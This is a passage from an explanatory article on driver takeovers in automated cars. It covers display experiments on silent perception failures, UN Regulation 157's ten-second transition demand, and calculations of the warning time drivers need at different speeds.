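- The objects that the car had detected, each in a coloured box with a label.
- The path that the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, with the area it would need to stop.
- The detected objects and the planned path together.

Each driver used one kind of display, either by day or at night, and went through six silent failures. In three of them, the driver could see the hazard as it developed, for example a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as a parked vehicle in front of a pedestrian. The display revealed the failure indirectly, by omitting the box around the pedestrian or by showing a planned path that ran straight through them.

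Boxes around detected objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while showing the planned path did more to build trust. The statistical analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers mainly by improving awareness. If so, the boxes are the better choice for safety. Trust is useful only if the car is reliable, and a driver who trusts the car more may be slower to intervene during a silent failure.

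The displays are difficult to use because a driver has to notice that a box is missing. They also work only if the driver is looking through the windscreen, which is required at Level 2 but not at Level 3. After six failures in one session, participants would have learned to expect more, but on the road a driver might see thousands of correct boxes before the first missing one.

Wang and colleagues left the car's numerical confidence out of the display to avoid overloading drivers. Their experiment therefore supports showing drivers what the car has detected, but it does not test whether they benefit from seeing its uncertainty. During a silent failure, a continuous display of variance would look reassuring, while a missing box can still reveal the error.

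### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems, calls the takeover request a transition demand. The system must keep driving while it waits for the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a controlled stop. The manoeuvre may start at once if the car or the system has a severe failure, but otherwise no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. The first version limited such systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

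Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers ten seconds to take over, as Liang, Calvert and colleagues note in a separate paper. This matches the slowest response in the real-traffic study and is slightly longer than the 8.7 seconds that the ten recommended budgets imply.

The rule assumes that the car can still drive safely for those 10 seconds, but a warning based on variance is a sign that it may not be able to. If the signal rises three seconds before the model steers out of its lane, a driver who uses the full 10 seconds takes control seven seconds too late, and at 130 km/h the car covers about 253 metres in those seven seconds. A Level 3 car would therefore need a second system to keep it safe while the driver gets ready, and the variance signal would have to trigger that system first.

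### Warning time, speed and distance

Three seconds is the interval at which Michelmore and colleagues' signal worked best in their slow simulator drives, and learned monitors on larger planners have mostly given less. A car covers these distances in three and ten seconds:

| Speed | Distance in 3 s (m) | Distance in 10 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 40 | 134 |
| 100 km/h | 83 | 278 |
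| 130 km/h | 108 | 361 |

Whether that is far enough depends on what the driver has to do. Suppose the car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v. The driver starts to brake after a response time t_r, and the car then slows at a constant rate a. To stop in time, the distance covered during the warning time T must be at least the distance covered before braking plus the braking distance:

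$$vT \ge v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \ge t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

With hard braking on a dry road, a is about 7 metres per second squared. The table applies the formula to three response times from the experiments: that of a driver ready to brake at a signal, the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection, and that of the slowest drivers in the study that Pipkorn and colleagues used to plan their own experiment.

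| Response time | Warning needed at 30 mph (s) | At 100 km/h (s) | At 130 km/h (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2.7 s | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 6 s | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

A three-second warning could therefore help an alert Level 2 driver in town, and perhaps at speeds up to 100 km/h, though at 100 km/h it leaves almost no margin. These figures assume that the driver brakes hard immediately. A driver who first has to work out what is wrong will need more time, while one who only has to correct a slow drift from the lane may need less.

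Three seconds is too short for the average driver in the experiments, even at 30 mph. That driver would begin to brake 4 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 25 mph. At 130 km/h, the car would hit the obstacle at about 122 km/h.

An automatic brake that reacted to the same signal without delay would stop the car within 13 metres at 30 mph and within 93 metres at 130 km/h. Both are shorter than the distance available, although the margin at 130 km/h is only 15 metres, or about 0.4 seconds of travel at that speed. So a warning of two or three seconds can be long enough for automatic braking even when it is too short for the driver to respond. However, the car would also make an emergency stop at every false alarm.

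A gentler response could reduce the harm without that drawback. If the car at 130 km/h began to slow at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it made the request, and the average driver braked hard after 2.7 seconds, the impact speed would be about 79 km/h instead of 122, which is still enough for a severe crash.

The experiments support giving a Level 3 driver who is reading or holding a phone about 9 or 10 seconds' notice before the car needs help, with a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond. Predictive variance could provide that much notice if it rises because of conditions that build up gradually, such as thickening fog or the start of a snowstorm. The car could then ask for a takeover while its model is still driving well.
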